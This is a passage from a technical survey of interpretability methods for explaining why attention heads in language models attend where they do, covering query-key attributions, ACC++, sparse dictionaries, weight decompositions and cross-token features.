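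On some prompts, why heads attend where they do is most of what needs explaining, and the researchers call their own graphs "essentially useless" for these. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continues with "Sally". The graph shows arrows from latents on the earlier "Sally" straight to the prediction, but omits the fact that "Aunt" came before "Sally" both times. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to tokens near option B, with no indication of how the model picked that option. Working manually, the researchers found three latents that were active on correct answers and mattered in experiments, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

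Circuits traced with the suites' transcoders have the same problem. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that can load Gemma 2 2B with its Gemma Scope transcoders and build a graph from one prompt. They warn that the resulting circuits often miss features relevant to attention, since the graph's arrows are computed with attention patterns frozen. Freezing was still common in 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does it for language models, and *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], leaves the causes of the attention pattern, "a separate, harder problem", to future work.

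### Putting attention back into the graph

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic took up the postponed question of why a head attends where it does. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, they apply the decomposition above to the heads that matter for a given prompt and rank the terms by size. They call the result query-key attributions.

The first step was to find which heads carried the influence between latents. In a graph built on transcoders, an edge can connect latents many layers apart. If there are $L$ layers between them and $H$ heads in each, the influence can pass through any one head in a layer or skip the layer, so there are $(H+1)^L$ routes, without counting token positions. With 16 heads per layer and five layers, that is about 1.4 million routes.

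Kamath and colleagues considered three ways to keep each arrow to a single layer of attention. The first replaces the attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose latents are carried by combinations of heads. The second adds SAEs for the attention outputs to the graph. The third, which they chose, uses SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and draws arrows only between neighbouring layers. In the first two, errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs. The third loses the linear influence through MLPs that transcoders provided, and the influence it measures through them may hold only for the prompt being studied.

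The procedure also suits the existing suites, whose residual-stream SAEs decompose the vector that the next layer's heads take as input. Someone with a Gemma model could use published dictionaries for every step.

Take an arrow from latent $j$ at source $s$ to latent $k$ in the next layer at $t$. Its attention part is a sum over heads, and Kamath and colleagues call the contribution of head $h$ its head loading:

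$$\ell_h = z_{s,j}\,z_{t,k}\,\big(\mathbf{d}_k^{\top} U_h\,\mathbf{d}_j\big)\,A^{(h)}_{ts} .$$

The matrix $U_h$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The factor in brackets measures how well the direction of latent $j$, once transformed by $U_h$, matches the direction of latent $k$, and the last factor is the attention weight. An analyst picks an arrow that crosses positions, looks up the heads with the largest loadings, and lists those heads' query-key terms for the same two tokens. To test an explanation, the researchers steer the model by strengthening or weakening particular latents while it runs, and observe what changes.

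### Induction, antonyms and multiple choice

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the last token. Their attention scores favored names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" latents at "Sally", but only in the attention-score computation of heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads in the model. When they removed the latents, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The intervention left the values unchanged, so the effect must have come through attention.

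Some earlier heads had already copied the information about "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. Their attention scores came mostly from latents for first names on the query side and latents for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. Content therefore seems to explain at least part of why these heads attend to the previous token, whereas the usual account of induction attributes this to position. How much position contributes here is unknown, because the researchers left it out of their analysis.

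Several interactions can operate in one head at once. When the prompt has "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Query-side latents for "Mary" interacted with key-side latents for "token after 'Mary'", while latents for names of aunts and uncles on the two sides interacted with each other. The cross terms between these two matches were weak, so a single pair of directions could not have produced the score. Kamath and colleagues call even this two-part account "a dramatic oversimplification". They also saw other contributions, including one from the query-side bias that favoured name tokens in general.

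In the antonym case, the model is asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small) and answers "grand" (big). The earlier graph had arrows from latents for smallness to latents for largeness. The team had suspected heads that reverse a meaning, but could not say why such heads would be active on this prompt. In the new analysis, the team traced the arrows to a limited group of heads whose scores depended on latents for "opposite" on the query side and, to a lesser degree, latents for adjectives on the key side. When the team suppressed the "opposite" latents, the model shifted from "grand" toward "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible".

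For the multiple-choice question, the responsible heads attended to option B because latents for "correct answer" were active there. Part of this attention came from the query-side bias, so these heads always favour correct answers. Another part came from latents indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" latents on option B and injected them on option A or C, and report that the changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism. They could not establish how the model computes the "correct answer" latents. The graph suggested that it combines "1945" with the end of the war, but error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

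### Heads that check whether two things agree

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model retrieves the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, which is the method one would expect.

The researchers traced the "Yes" back to a latent for plausible properties of things, and the "No" to a latent for discordant statements. Both latents got strong input from the "banana" token, from latents for bananas and for rather generic kinds of noun. These inputs differed a little between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite results. However, one set of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the inputs in the yellow case, and another set, the discordance heads, carried them in the red case.

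The query-key attributions explain the switch. In the concordance heads, yellow on the query side paired with banana on the key side raised the attention score, and red paired with banana lowered it. In the discordance heads, the signs were reversed. A graph with frozen attention patterns would have had similar arrows from "banana" in both cases and left out the comparison that decided the answer, because that comparison took place inside the attention scores.

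To test this, the researchers changed only the query-side input to these heads, weakening a yellow latent and strengthening a red one. On the prompt about a yellow banana, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer flipped to "No", even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" with the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" with the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, all of which have to fit, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to show that the statement is false.

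The same heads seem to play a similar role in arithmetic. The model output "Yes" for "18+5=23" and "No" for "18+6=23". At the token "23", latents for numbers in steps of five interacted with latents for "5" or "6", again with opposite signs in the two sets of heads. The researchers found no clear sign that the model had first calculated the sum. They call their conclusion preliminary and don't know how wide a range of properties these heads can check.

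A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applies query-key attributions to an attention head processing poetry. The head attends from the word "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The leading interactions involved an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, whereas an ordinary induction head would match a repeated token.

These results are strong for the prompts they cover, because the interventions acted on the latents and heads that the analysis had identified. But the cases were hand-picked, and all come from one model whose weights are not public. Kamath and colleagues do not report how much of a typical attention score the pairs of latents account for.

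### Errors, inhibition, cooperating heads and position

That missing figure matters because an attention score multiplies two reconstructions. If latents and bias supply 80 percent of what a head reads on the query side and 80 percent on the key side, the terms free of error make up only $0.8 \times 0.8$, or 64 percent, of the score. The actual share could be higher or lower, because a dictionary's FVU averages over all directions, while a head reads only a few, which the dictionary may reconstruct better or worse than average.

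A second weakness is that query-key attributions make inhibition hard to find. They explain scores, but a head may attend to one token because something lowered the score of another, as the "board" and "chalk" example shows. One can compute the terms at every source, including the negative ones, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out the important negative terms and found the ones they report by hand.

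*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) addresses this with ACC++, a method that works on the attention weight itself. For one head and one pair of tokens, ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and projects each output onto the head's singular vectors, which gives a list of candidate causes. It then removes the candidates with the largest effect on the weight one at a time, recomputing the softmax over all sources after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. A candidate that raises every score equally has no effect on the weight, so ACC++ doesn't count it as a cause.

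On the "Mary and John" task in Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit has 215 connections under ACC++, down from 7,086 under an earlier version that used a linear substitute for the softmax. ACC++ also defines its candidates more narrowly, so the change to the softmax doesn't explain the whole reduction. Franco and colleagues argue that narrower signals are easier to describe in words. In an automated test, 63 percent of the resulting signals were rated interpretable in GPT-2 Small, but only 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B. The test only checks whether a description does better than chance.

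Heads also act together. Kamath and colleagues had to steer up to a tenth of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". They suspect that when some heads stop attending, heads in later layers compensate. As evidence, they note that steering fewer than half as many heads was enough when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. Ameisen and colleagues had described a related potential problem, attention superposition, in which one attention behaviour is spread over several heads that each also serve other behaviours. An account of each head alone may then be needlessly complicated or misleading.

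*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version that has sparse attention patterns. A single arrow in an attribution graph for the ordinary model ran through more than forty heads, compared with five for the sparse model. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90 percent of the attribution took on average 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. The number of heads that share a behaviour therefore depends partly on training, and the suites describe models that were not trained to keep that number low.

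The last gap is position. If a text mentions several aunts, the model should usually repeat the most recent name, but latents for names can't explain that preference by themselves. Kamath and colleagues present their formula for attention without rotary encoding and say it extends to the common variants. ACC++ handles rotation by applying it to the token vectors before the analysis, so one matrix $\Omega$ works for all distances.

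### Query-key tables from the suites' own latents

Everything so far starts from a particular prompt, but anyone can compute the weights $w_{ij}$ without one, using a published dictionary and the model's weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed them for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

They normalised each latent's decoder direction and multiplied it by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. This gives the latent a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_i$ in each head. The scaled dot products $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ form a table with a row and a column for every latent in the dictionary. They then applied the softmax to each row, as if a query containing only latent $i$ divided its attention among all the latents.

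Two groups of latents stand out in these tables. A query specialist is a latent that gives more than 95 percent of this simulated attention to its top ten keys in at least one head. A key hub is a latent that receives, on average, more than 25 percent of the simulated attention of each of its top ten queries.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
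| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

The exact shares mean little. Liu and Deng concede that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Normalising a single direction also scales it up to the size of a whole residual-stream vector, although a real latent shares the stream with about a hundred others. This inflates the scores, and larger scores make a softmax more concentrated. The simulation also has thousands of single latents compete for attention, whereas in the model the competition is between tokens that each have many latents. The ranking of latents is more reliable. In the layers of Gemma 2 9B that Liu and Deng checked, the average correlations between rankings with and without the normalisation were about 0.88 to 0.98.

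In both Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, which matches Gemma 2's alternation between local and full attention. Llama 3.1 8B has no such alternation, and its tables do not show the pattern. This suggests that the tables reflect something real about the models.

Liu and Deng also tested the tables on actual text. They ran the model on the passage where a specialist is most active, removed the specialist from the residual stream, and measured how much the predicted head's attention changed. For comparison, they removed a non-specialist latent active at the same position. Removing the specialist had the larger effect in 93 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer, and the typical ratio between the two effects ranged from 43 to more than 2,000. Key hubs had the larger effect in 88 to 98 percent of pairs, with typical ratios of 9 to 37.

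Those ratios probably overstate the specialists' relative influence, because Liu and Deng matched the comparison latents by the length of their decoder directions and not by activation. The specialist was at its peak on the chosen passage, while the comparison latent only had to be active, so removing the specialist would often have taken away a larger vector. The absolute effects on attention were moderate. When a query specialist was removed, the median Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two attention patterns was between 0.01 and 0.25. For a head that had split its attention evenly between two tokens, this is equivalent to moving to a split somewhere from 57/43 to 81/19.

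Even with more latents, a table of this kind would not fully explain attention. It contains no activations, so it lists pairs that could interact rather than those that do on a given text. It also leaves out the rotation for position and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Liu and Deng sorted latents by whether their directions point to a coherent group of tokens, such as forms of the word "trust". In most layers of both Gemma models, the latents without such a group had higher attention scores on average. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, however, latents that recognise particular input tokens could score higher than the rest. A latent that looks meaningless from the words it promotes may therefore have a clear function in directing attention, which labels based on those words would not show.

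## Methods that find query and key features directly

A residual-stream SAE learns to reconstruct the whole stream, although any one attention head uses only a small part of it. A dictionary made for attention would instead pair a query direction with a key direction in each entry. It would succeed if it reproduced the attention pattern, even if it reconstructed the queries and keys badly. Since 2024, several groups have looked for such pairs by training dictionaries, comparing queries and keys statistically, or analysing the weights.

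### Sparse masks on pairs of latents

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, made an early attempt to find query and key features directly, in layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small. They started from the fact that the softmax turns all low attention scores into weights near zero. Differences among low scores therefore hardly matter, and a dictionary that has to reconstruct queries and keys exactly wastes latents on those differences.

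The researchers trained two sparse networks together. Both took the normalised residual stream as input; one produced the queries for all 12 heads in the layer and the other produced the keys. The main losses compared the resulting attention pattern with the model's own. Each network had 2,400 latents, of which 14 to 20 were active on a typical token. When the researchers briefly tried the usual objective of reconstructing the vectors, they needed about 16,000 latents for comparably good patterns.

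A further round of training selects the pairs that matter. Let $a_i(t)$ be the activation of query latent $i$ at position $t$, $b_j(s)$ that of key latent $j$ at position $s$, and $m^h_{ij}$ the dot product of their decoder directions in head $h$. Leaving out biases, the score becomes

$$S^h_{ts} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\; c^h_{ij}\, m^h_{ij}\; b_j(s) ,$$

where $c^h_{ij}$ is a learned mask that starts at one. A penalty pushes each mask value toward zero unless the pattern suffers. Of the roughly 69 million entries ($2{,}400 \times 2{,}400 \times 12$), training removed more than 99.9 percent and left between 25,000 and 51,000.

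To check the result, the researchers put the rebuilt patterns into the running model. This recovered almost all of the performance lost when the pattern is set to zero, but that loss is fairly small, so the test is lenient. They also looked at two heads in layer 10 with known roles in the "Mary and John" task. In both, the most active pair had a key latent for names. Another query latent, active on titles that come before names, attended to the same key latent, so more than one query latent can cause these heads to attend to a name.

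The researchers found many other pairs opaque. Between 80 and 95 percent of the latents also died in training, over a wide range of settings. This may mean that attention uses few features, but the researchers suspected that their training method was also a cause. Memory is a practical obstacle, because the full table has to exist before training can make it sparse. With 16,384 latents on each side and 16 heads, the table would have more than four billion entries per layer.

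### One partner for each latent

In 2025 an Anthropic team avoided the table by allowing each query latent a single partner. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, call this QK diagonalization. They pass a head's queries through one encoder and its keys through another, and count only the product of query latent $i$ with key latent $i$:

$$S_{ts} \approx \sum_i a_i(q_t)\, b_i(k_s) .$$

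Training adjusts the encoders until the softmax of these sums matches the head's pattern, while penalties keep the number of active latents small. Each term has rank 1, meaning its table of scores over all pairs of positions is a single column multiplied by a single row.

A head of size $d_h$ already computes each score as a sum of $d_h$ products, one for each coordinate of the query and key, so the dictionary is useful only if it needs far fewer active terms. Jermyn and colleagues could not find a rank-1 setup that used so few terms and also matched the patterns well, by which they meant a normalised squared error of about 0.25 or less.

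In almost every variant, only about a thousand latents contributed much, and all of them were for induction. The rest stopped activating or, when the team trained on all the heads of a layer together, tended to cancel one another out. Unlike in an SAE, adding latents did not reduce the error. The induction latents were quite specific. One was for induction on surnames, and another was for induction on syllables within words that start with C or K.

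The team presented all this as preliminary and suspected that no reasonable number of rank-1 pairs can reproduce how attention patterns form. The figures from GPT-2 Small fit that suspicion. At most 480 query latents survived training, so 25,000 pairs over 12 heads give each surviving latent at least four partners per head on average. If each latent can have only one partner, the dictionary needs a separate copy of the latent for every partner. The team moved on to a version in which each latent has a vector on either side instead of a number, so that its term can have a higher rank. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, where they train Lorsa, a replacement for the whole attention layer.

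### Measuring the rank of a known feature

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues measure how many dimensions a single query-key feature takes up. Their method doesn't require training a dictionary, but the researcher must be able to name the feature in advance.

For each query $q$, they collect keys $k^+$ that match it in the chosen respect and keys $k^-$ that do not, while holding everything else as constant as possible. They then compute

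$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\big] .$$

Anything the matching and non-matching keys share cancels, so what remains is due to the match. The singular value decomposition of this $d_h \times d_h$ matrix gives paired directions in query space and key space. The feature's rank is the number of directions needed to capture 99 percent of the matrix's squared size.

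The method found the correct ranks in small attention heads trained on an artificial task with two known features, as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. Heads with too few dimensions put the features in shared dimensions, and the estimates were wrong.

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B Instruct. Some heads in these models act as filters. Given a list of items and a category, they attend to the items in that category. For each of five categories, including fruits and vehicles, the feature had rank 1. To test these features, the researchers exchanged the five-dimensional category part of two keys, so that a fruit's key had the category part of an animal's. Much of the attention moved with it, and exchanging a random five-dimensional part had far less effect. Some attention did not move, so these heads must also use something else.

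Other prompts place nine objects in nine boxes, and the model must name the box that holds one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the answer from the order of the objects or the identity of the jam. The order feature had rank 2 or 3, and the identity feature had rank 9 or 10. Swapping either feature moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. A match of rank 9 or 10 cannot be a single rank-1 pair, which gives some independent support to the Anthropic team's suspicion.

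The method also divides a score into contributions from order and identity, plus a remainder that shows how much is still unexplained. It does not discover features that nobody thought to look for.

### Directions from the weights alone

The singular vectors of $\Omega$, which Franco and Crovella used to split attention scores, provide paired directions without training. However, it was unclear why they should correspond to features, since singular vectors are always at right angles to one another even when the model's features are not.

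*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studied this in a toy model that learns its features and its attention head together. In one run, 20 features shared 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend whenever feature $w_0$ was in the query token and $w_1$ in the key token. After training, $\Omega$ had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along $w_0$ and $w_1$.

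They also prove a general version. Let the columns of $X$ and $Y$ be all the features that can occur in query and key tokens. If the head should attend exactly when $x_1$ meets $y_1$, the trained $\Omega$ has rank 1, with singular vectors

$$u_1 \propto (XX^{\top})^{-1}x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto (YY^{\top})^{-1}y_1 .$$

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact. When the researchers made the features as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75. With 20 pairs to attend to, the features moved during training until the important ones were at right angles, which removes the apparent conflict.

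Nobody can observe the true features of a real model, so the researchers tested indirectly whether singular vectors match features. If they do, and only a few relevant features are present, a few singular vectors should account for a head's preference for one token over the others. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, one to four were typically enough for the heads involved in the "Mary and John" task. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but left the singular values unchanged, the effect disappeared, so it does not come merely from a few large singular values.

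This is good evidence that the directions are special, but weaker evidence that each one is a feature. As in Franco and Crovella's earlier work, the count ignores directions that lowered the preference. The theory also covers only a single head with no more relevant features than dimensions. In toy runs that broke this condition, some features shared directions, although most singular vectors still aligned.

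### Attention-causal communication

ACC++ and its predecessor, attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella introduced in 2025, are also based on singular vectors. ACC chose the components that influence a head separately from the directions they write along, while ACC++ considers components and directions together. Most of the signals ACC++ selects consist of one component's output along a single direction.

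ACC++ traces the circuit for a prompt using a single run of the model and no trained dictionary. Franco and colleagues start at the components that directly affect the answer, find the signals behind each head's attention, and repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals. On a task about gendered pronouns, the average circuit in Gemma 2 2B had 8 components under ACC++, down from 121 under ACC.

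To check faithfulness, they removed selected signals from GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma models during the "Mary and John" task. This often changed performance measurably, while the residual stream's cosine similarity to the original stayed at about 0.99. The circuits also overlapped heavily with those found by older methods that replace activations one at a time.

In one case, ACC++ finds a signal that closely matches an SAE latent that Ge and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Their latent represents an entity after "and", and it matters when the right name comes second. In ACC++, four heads mark that name with a signal that an automated labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, the head that reads this signal relied on more general structural cues instead.

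The signals explain only attention. ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to send a signal. The user must also choose the attention weight below which a head no longer counts as attending, and Franco and colleagues offer only a rule of thumb for choosing it.

### Rules for when a latent is active

A circuit found for one prompt may not apply to another. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) aimed for descriptions that hold on any text. They trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and tried to express each output latent as a list of rules about the latents entering the layer.

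A skip-gram rule such as "[If] … [then]" predicts that the output latent is active when "then" follows an earlier "If". To find such rules, the researchers take the 100 key latents that most strongly promote the output latent through the head's value matrix. For each key latent, they take the 100 query latents with the highest attention scores, which gives 10,000 candidate pairs. They then rank the pairs by weights or by estimated effect on a small sample of text.

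They tested 100 randomly chosen output latents per head. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of them well, although the rules did worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate passages where a latent was most active from passages where it was completely inactive. It left out passages with activations in between.

An absence rule describes a latent that some other token suppresses. For example, one first-layer latent is active at the end of web addresses, on the pattern "[://] … [com]", but it weakens if "twitter" occurs in the text and draws the head's attention away. Examples of a latent's strongest activity don't show this competition because they lack the suppressing token. The researchers confirmed the effect by inserting suppressing words before suitable passages, and the latents became weaker as more copies were added.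 The paper's estimates of how common absence rules are range from over a quarter of latents in the first layer to a majority of those with skip-gram rules.

They also found a few counting latents, including one that tends to become more active as "games" recurs. The method misses cases where several pairs of latents jointly determine the score. It also assumes that the latent that attracts attention is the one whose content the head copies, which is wrong for a head that selects a token by position and copies its meaning.

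### Heads across the whole range of text

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) took a more exploratory approach in *HeadVis*. They built an interactive tool that shows a head's attention on many texts, along with summary statistics and, for any two tokens, the query-key attributions described earlier. They used it on heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One early head was known for measuring the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Across ordinary text, it also links the pieces of long words and the pieces of years, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and, for example, "776". In the attributions for individual years, a latent for "1" on the key side was paired with a latent for the three-digit ending on the query side. This seemed to explain the head's behaviour on years fully, but when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended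 strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed that limit, so a correct explanation of several prompts did not give a general rule for the head.

Another head seemed to connect places and people for no clear reason. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", with one foreign city in each. In 98 percent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but the head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47. Cities in other countries come out near zero, so they receive more attention. Many of the head's natural examples did not fit this pattern, and the researchers regard it as only part of what the head does.

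A head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions posed the opposite problem. It does many similar things, such as picking out the relevant speaker in a dialogue, but each involves different latents. The latents for these kinds of relevant content are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, and the head's key matrix brings them close together. The researchers' best guess is that this is one high-rank behaviour. If they are right, a list of query-key pairs would split a single reason for attending into many entries.

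### Splitting the query and key matrices

Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the field did not know how to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. A day later, the interpretability company Goodfire published a method that splits a model's weights into parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to all 24 weight matrices in the layers of a small language model, which has 67 million parameters and four layers with six attention heads each.

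The method writes each matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents. A query subcomponent $c$ has a direction $v_c$ that it reads from the residual stream and a direction $u^h_c$ that it writes into the queries of head $h$. Key subcomponents work the same way. A query subcomponent $c$ and a key subcomponent $c'$ therefore add

$$(x_t \cdot v_c)\,\big(u^h_c \cdot R_{\tau}\,u^h_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_s)$$

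to the score, where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for tokens $\tau$ positions apart. Training looks for subcomponents of which only a few matter at any position. It turns the others down in random combinations, and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and requires the model's output to stay the same.

In the second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents remained in use, so each head has only 720 possible pairs. Nearly all of them have weight in several heads. One query subcomponent, active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, interacts with a key subcomponent for "it" to detect phrases such as "it is". Another query subcomponent is active on almost every token, and removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them. Removing other query subcomponents had little effect on average attention.

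The decomposition is only partly faithful to the original model. With only the subcomponents judged important at each position, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Turning down the subcomponents judged unimportant should be harmless, but a search for the most harmful combination made the outputs diverge by 0.83 (in Kullback–Leibler divergence) after 20 steps and by 25 after 160 steps. The latter is more than a third of the divergence from setting every weight matrix to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search is not necessarily desirable, but accept that the decomposition is not robust to searches of this length.

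### Changing the model instead

All these methods analyze the model's attention without changing it. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues change the model so that there is less attention to explain. They give each pair of positions a gate that is open with probability $\sigma(q_t \cdot k_s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. They then train the model further to minimize the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen limit.

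GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections, fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuits that account for 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer on several tasks. The circuits in the sparse models had up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections.

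The remaining connections still depend on products of queries and keys, so explaining why a head attends to a particular position is the same kind of problem, though it comes up less often. Any explanation also describes the altered model, and similar loss and benchmark scores do not show that the original computes its answers in the same way. An existing suite's dictionaries would need testing on the altered model's activations before anyone relied on them.

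### Prompts, heads and whole models

| Method | Unit | Scope of a description | Heads covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse pair masks | Query latent with key latent | All inputs | Three layers of GPT-2 Small |
| QK diagonalization | Query latent with its one partner | All inputs | Single heads and single layers |
| Contrastive covariances | Subspace for a named feature | All inputs, for that feature | A few selected heads in two models |
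| Singular vectors | Paired directions from the weights | All inputs, but unlabelled | Tested on heads for one task |
| ACC++ | One component's output along one direction | One prompt | Heads in the traced circuit |
| Rules | Condition on incoming latents | All inputs | All of GPT-2 Small, with 100 latents sampled per head |
| HeadVis | The head itself | Many texts, with attributions for single prompts | All of Gemma 3 1B in a public demo |
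| Weight subcomponents | Query piece with key piece | All inputs | All 24 heads of a 67-million-parameter model |

Three of these methods have therefore been applied to every head of some model. Only the weight subcomponents decompose all of a model's query and key matrices, and Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted mainly one layer in detail. The rules cover a sample of each head's outputs, and the Gemma 3 1B demo lets people inspect heads without decomposing them.

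The query-key tables that Liu and Deng computed from published latents are the closest thing to a complete account for the models that the suites cover. In the work described here, nobody has trained or tested a query-key dictionary for every head of a Gemma or Llama model. It is also doubtful that such a dictionary could consist of single pairs of directions, however many, because of the high-rank features in the box prompts and perhaps in the answer-selecting head.

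## Features that link several tokens

Query-key methods describe when a head attends, but most leave out what the head copies. A full description of one transfer between tokens specifies the source token, the destination token and the content that moves between them. A feature that specifies all three is a cross-token feature. Each latent in the suites belongs to a single position, but many depend on earlier text, so they are easy to mistake for cross-token features.

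### Context inside one vector

An SAE latent at position $t$ is a function of one activation vector. Attention has already put information from earlier tokens into that vector, so the latent can respond to text hundreds of tokens back. In the blackboard text, the "board" latent is active at the second "black" only because "blackboard" came earlier.

To see what such a latent leaves out, take a head with attention pattern $A$, and suppose a feature reads its content at the source along a direction $w$. Each source $s$ contributes $c_{ts}$, and the destination receives the total $z_t$:

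$$c_{ts} = A_{ts}\,(w\cdot x_s), \qquad z_t = \sum_{s\le t} c_{ts} .$$

A cross-token feature keeps the separate terms, while a latent on the attention output is computed only from their totals. Different attention patterns can therefore give that latent the same activation, as with the two copies of "board".

A latent at one position can nevertheless record a relation between tokens. In the "Mary and John" task, Kissane and colleagues found attention-output latents in GPT-2 Small that were active on the repeated name and indicated whether its first occurrence came before or after "and". To test this interpretation, they replaced the attention outputs at that position with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but left the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93 percent of its preference for the right name, on a scale where zero is the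 result of deleting the outputs. It kept about 43 percent when the prompts instead changed only "and" to "alongside". An ordinary attention dictionary could therefore find a relation among three tokens, because the model had already condensed it into one vector.

### Binding an attribute to an entity

Texts about "the red box and the blue cup" and "the blue box and the red cup" both activate latents for red, box, blue and cup. A list of latents that are active somewhere in the text can't distinguish the two. A model that kept only such a list could not determine the cup's colour, because that requires binding each colour to the right object.

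A residual-stream dictionary can sometimes represent a link between tokens at a single position. In "red box", a head that attends to the previous token can copy "red" into the vector at "box", which then carries both. The dictionary can represent this with a latent for the colour and a latent for the object, both active at "box".

The phrase "the box and the cup are red and blue respectively" is harder, because the mask keeps "cup" from receiving information from later tokens. The model could instead copy the object onto the colour word, or it could mark both "cup" and "blue" as the second item in their lists and let a later head match the marks. One such mark is the "second item" signal found in GPT-2 Small with ACC++. A dictionary may well have a "second item" latent that is active on both words, but the binding depends on a head comparing the two marks, and no latent at either position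 represents that comparison.

In the box prompts in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, heads found the right box partly by the object's identity and partly by its place in the order, which suggests that models combine methods. Latents for "jam" and "fourth item" could therefore both be accurate without showing how much a head relies on each. The experiment used no sparse dictionary, so it doesn't show whether the suites' latents separate the two signals.

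### What attention-output SAEs record

The attention dictionaries in the suites come closest to cross-token features, because they learn from what the heads deliver. For a dictionary on $Z$, a latent's activation before the threshold splits exactly by head $k$ and source $s$:

$$\sum_k \sum_{s\le t} A^{(k)}_{ts}\,\big(v^{(k)}_s\cdot e_k\big) + b ,$$

where $v^{(k)}_s$ is the value vector of head $k$ at the source and $e_k$ is the part of the latent's encoder direction that applies to that head. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. For any given text, it shows which earlier tokens made the latent active.

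However, this split applies only to that text. As Jermyn and colleagues point out, an attention-output latent has no fixed assignment to heads, since their contributions vary from prompt to prompt. The latent also activates only at destination tokens. An analyst can collect the passages where "board" is expected next, but the dictionary doesn't record how strongly each earlier token represented "board" as something to copy.

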